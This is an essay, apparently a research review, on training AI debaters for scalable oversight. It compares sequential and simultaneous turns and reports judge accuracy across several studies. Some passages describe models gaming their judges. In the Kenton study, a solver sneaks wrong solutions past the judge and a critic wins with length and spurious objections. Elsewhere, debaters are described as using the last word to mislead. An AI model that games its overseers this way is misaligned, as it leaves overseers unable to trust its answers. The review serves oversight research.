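Debaters might also learn to open vaguely if the judge doesn't penalise vagueness enough, because a precise opening gives the opponent something to refute. In a sequential debate, Alice has this incentive from her first speech. In a simultaneous debate with several rounds, both debaters have it, since each reads the other's opening before round two. In a simultaneous debate with only one speech each, the incentive disappears, but a bold false claim also becomes less risky because the opponent can't respond to it.

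The effect of turn order depends a lot on whether the judge trains alongside the debaters. A judge that does could learn to distrust new claims in a final speech, but a fixed judge can't.

### Training on single speeches

The first published attempt to train debaters for oversight didn't let them reply to each other. In a 2023 Anthropic progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes debates in which two copies of the company's Claude 2 model each gave one speech without seeing the other's. The questions were about stories the judge couldn't see. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan hoped the models could still write good opening statements and rebut the most obvious objections in advance.

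After each debate, the winning speech received a reward equal to the margin of the judge's preference, and the losing speech received an equal penalty. In some runs, the judge trained too, using the correct answers. That judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that trained without reading the speeches stayed at about 67%. Judges weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. The update doesn't compare turn orders.

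Simultaneous turns make debate a game of imperfect information, which could affect training. In self-play, a debater that can't see the opponent's speech learns to answer the arguments that the current version of the model usually makes. If argument A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, training could cycle through them without settling on one. This may be one reason Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous debates to be harder to learn.

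NYU's Alignment Research Group also started with single simultaneous speeches, following Anthropic's example. The researchers wanted feedback on their training method before extending it, and they described debates with several turns as the more interesting case. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of which turn order they thought was better.

The NYU researchers argued that even a debate without replies can teach debaters to anticipate an opponent, since the reward depends on beating one. Their method of selecting speeches encouraged this by having the model write two possible speeches for the other side and scoring each candidate speech against both. Anthropic had scored each candidate against a stock sentence that only named the opponent's answer. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but the same was true of the baselines without a real debate, so the early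 results didn't show that competition caused the higher accuracy.

### Self-play over two rounds

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the same group then trained debaters that could reply. The debates had two rounds of simultaneous turns and were again on questions about hidden stories. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts in earlier experiments. It read the two sides in random order.

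The training data came from branching debates. In the first round, one debater wrote two alternative speeches and its opponent wrote one. Each alternative led to its own second round, where the same debater again wrote two. This gave four complete debates and three pairs of alternative speeches. The score for a second-round speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate, and the score for a first-round speech was the average over the two debates that followed from it. The model then learned to favour the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

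Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer at the same point in the same debate. If speaking second were an advantage, both would have it, so this method could also work with sequential turns. But because an opening is scored by how the debate ends, the method could reward a weak opening that sets up a strong last speech.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

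After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. If a debater's share of repeated quotations fell during training, that would suggest it was learning to save evidence for the end.

One of the published debates shows what such a move might look like. The question was why a family in a science fiction story was travelling together, and Debater B argued that they wanted to make money. In its last speech, B quoted the grandfather grumbling about "these '23 models" as proof that the family regretted an investment. The quotation has little to do with the question, but Debater A had no turn left to point that out. A single debate can't show whether training encouraged this.

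### What seeing the opponent's speech adds

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, which together help to show where its benefit comes from.

| Format | What the judge reads | What the debaters see of each other's case | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | Nothing | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two results averaged | Nothing | 72% |
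| Double consultancy | Both sides together | Nothing | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together | The opening speeches, before round two | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate come from letting the judge hear both sides. The other two could come from the debaters having read each other's openings, or from the difference in training, since the debaters had trained to beat an opponent and the consultants had trained to persuade a judge who heard only them.

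A one-turn version separates these causes. When each side gives a single speech, neither can see the other's, so debate and double consultancy are the same format at evaluation and differ only in how the models were trained. Before this training, judges were equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultants.

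Competition therefore improved the speeches even though neither debater read the opponent's. Perhaps an unsupported claim looks worse next to a speech with evidence, so debaters learn to provide evidence, while consultants don't need to.

Judges were also no more accurate after two turns than after one. So in this experiment, reading the opponent's opening added at most two points, and perhaps nothing. Sequential turns would let Bob read one more speech per round, but there is little reason to think that speech would have helped much when the others didn't.

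This might not hold for stronger debaters. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the small model's rebuttals were poor or the judge ignored good ones. The difficulty of the questions may matter too. On the two-thirds of questions where the debater picked the correct answer before this stage of training, debate and double consultancy were almost equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%. On the harder third, debate led, 65.7% to 62.0%. Either competitive training or the chance to reply could explain that lead.

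Judges were sometimes less accurate after reading a debate between prompted models than after reading the models' independent arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. Weak judges were right 57.0% of the time after reading independent arguments from the two models, and 49.2% after reading a five-round debate between them. Debate did worse in eight of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. The gap averaged 17 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set.

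Position bias is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers averaged the debate results over both orders. But the turn format is unclear, because they describe the debaters as alternating, while their formal definition has both respond to the previous round, which would make the turns simultaneous.

Trained debaters did slightly better than independent consultants in one study, and prompted debaters did worse in the other. The reason may be that models need training before their replies help a judge, but the studies also used very different tasks, models and judges, which could explain the results instead.

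### An answer followed by a critique

Some formats have to be sequential because the critic needs a solution to criticize. In the format that Elasky and colleagues tested in May 2026, the critic first reads the proposer's solution and responds to it. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

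The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
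| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, but it remained significant. The two small changes were not.

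Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done some checking in at least 91% of its correct verdicts. In the other two pairings, the figures were 31% and 53%, and the critic was no better than the judge. The researchers treat this condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

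They also removed the two rounds of speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the judge's score didn't measurably change, and its verdict was the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Almost all the benefit came from the one sequential step, in which the critic reads the solution and responds.

This result suggests that the order of later speeches matters little once a critic has examined the answer. The study didn't test sequential rebuttals, so it doesn't show whether they beat simultaneous ones. The result applies to judging finished debates, and the researchers leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

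In an online discussion of the study, someone who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject about equally often. When half the solutions are correct, for instance, a judge guessing at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts nine in ten. The earlier experiments had averaged plain accuracy over both speaking orders, which works because each debater defends the correct answer half the time.

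The researchers replied that their proposers choose their own answers and are right more than half the time, so a judge can get high accuracy by always agreeing with them. In consultancy, Opus 4.5 always agreed with the proposer, which gave it an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The researchers then recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. The three gains were still 13 to 14 points, and the other two pairings still showed no significant change.

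That answers the objection about scoring, but reading order may still influence the judges. The critic's response always comes after the solution, and in the later rounds the researchers always put the critic's speech second. A judge that favours whatever it reads last would side with the critic more often, which would raise the judge's score if the critic is usually right. The high rates of checking suggest that the three successful judges did more than defer to the last speaker. Showing them deliberately wrong critiques would be a better test.

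### Training a critic to win

The critics in that study had not been trained to win and were free to agree with the proposer, so they had little reason to exploit their position. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with a reason to do so in their 2026 study of reward hacking, which means learning to please the judge without doing the task well. A single model learned to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who gets a higher reward the more often the judge rejects her solution.

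When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, and her accuracy fell after an early peak. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with Bob's critiques. Alice's best accuracy was also slightly higher with the critiques (74.7% versus 72.6%), and a version that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long responses, and they fixed it by limiting critiques to 150 words. Bob also had the last word in these debates, which may have made the tactic more effective, but the study doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of speaking last. The word limit can also prevent Bob from explaining a real error clearly. The same paper describes a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which solutions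 became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, and letting Alice rebut the critique made up for this. The rebuttal gives the judge more to read and moves the last word from Bob to Alice, so either change could explain the improvement. Giving Bob a second critique after the rebuttal would help separate the two effects, since it would add another speech but return the last word to him.

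No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained debaters with both simultaneous and sequential turns. Carro and colleagues reviewed work on debate training in October 2026 and listed three studies: the one by Arnesen and colleagues, which used simultaneous turns, and the two in which a critic attacks a solution. The three studies used different tasks, models and training methods, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of turn order.

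A direct comparison would train one group of debaters in each format and then test both groups in both formats. If the debaters trained with simultaneous turns kept introducing new claims in their final speeches even when the opponent could reply, the habit would have come from training and not from the test format. The judge could also read each debate without the final speeches. If the judge became more accurate, the debaters would have learned to use the last word to mislead.
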